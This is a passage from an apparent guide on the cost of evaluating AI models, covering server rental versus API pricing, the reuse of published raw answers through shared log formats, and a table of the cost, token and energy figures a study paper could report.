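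Renting a server also saves money only if it is kept busy. Ten reasoning runs of the example study on Kimi K3 cost $765 at Moonshot's prices. Wickham's estimate of serving costs implies that a busy server rented for $32 an hour would finish the same runs in about five hours and cost $170. If the researcher's program instead sent one question at a time and got 60 tokens a second, the job would take nearly ten days and cost $7,400.

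Setting up the server takes skilled work, which could easily cost more than the $600 saved. Renting makes more sense for much larger jobs, or when the researcher needs a model that no provider can change during the study. It also lets the researcher read the GPUs' power sensors directly.

### Logs that others can reuse

A company may pay to test a model on a benchmark, and then a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same test. Hugging Face blames this repetition on the way people publish results, since a single accuracy figure in a PDF gives the next group no data to reuse.

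If researchers publish a model's raw answers, others can grade them by a different standard, estimate how much the runs vary or look for a particular kind of error without generating any new tokens. Raw answers also make smaller benchmarks possible. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* could test its rule for choosing tasks only because two leaderboards had published the result of every agent on every task, and it asks others to release the same information in a single plain file.

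Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for such records. It includes software that checks files and converts logs from widely used testing programs. By April 2026 its public collection on Hugging Face held results from dozens of contributors.

Hugging Face, which uses the format itself, argues that reusing each expensive result once would save more than all compression techniques combined. That seems too strong for agent benchmarks, where using each result twice halves the cost and compression already saves at least as much. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks in which agents train models, since no general method exists for shrinking those benchmarks.

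Sharing answers has limits. Answers from an old model can't be used to evaluate a new one, and published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. Some prompts also contain private information. LLMR can log settings and token counts without the text, which protects that information but prevents anyone from regrading the answers.

### What a paper should report

Usage records already contain most of the information needed to check a study's cost, so reporting it takes little work if the researcher turns on logging before the first query. The second column shows possible entries for ten reasoning runs of the example study.

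| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API, with the version name that the server returned |
| Dates | First and last query |
| Settings | Full prompt, effort level, output cap, tools and scaffold |
| Questions and runs | *N* = 1,000, *R* = 10, with the number of failed and repeated requests |
| Stopping rule | None, number of runs fixed in advance |
| Tokens | 5 million uncached input, no cached input, 50 million output including reasoning |
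| Money | $2,040 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, without discounts |
| Energy | 28 to 280 kWh, estimated from other models, for servers and buildings but not training |

LLMR logs the version that the server reports for every call, so you can see which system produced the answers, though this won't make them repeatable.

Reported spending should include pilots, discarded runs and grading, with grading listed separately. Ling and colleagues recommend reporting the number of questions, model calls, judge calls, human reviews and elapsed time separately, because a method can reduce one and increase another. Researchers who use a reduced benchmark should also explain how they chose the questions and give an interval for the estimated full score.

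It is more honest to report energy use as a range, stating what the estimate includes, than as a single figure with two decimal places. A researcher who ran the model privately can instead report a meter reading, the hardware, the equipment the meter covered and the number of requests processed at once.
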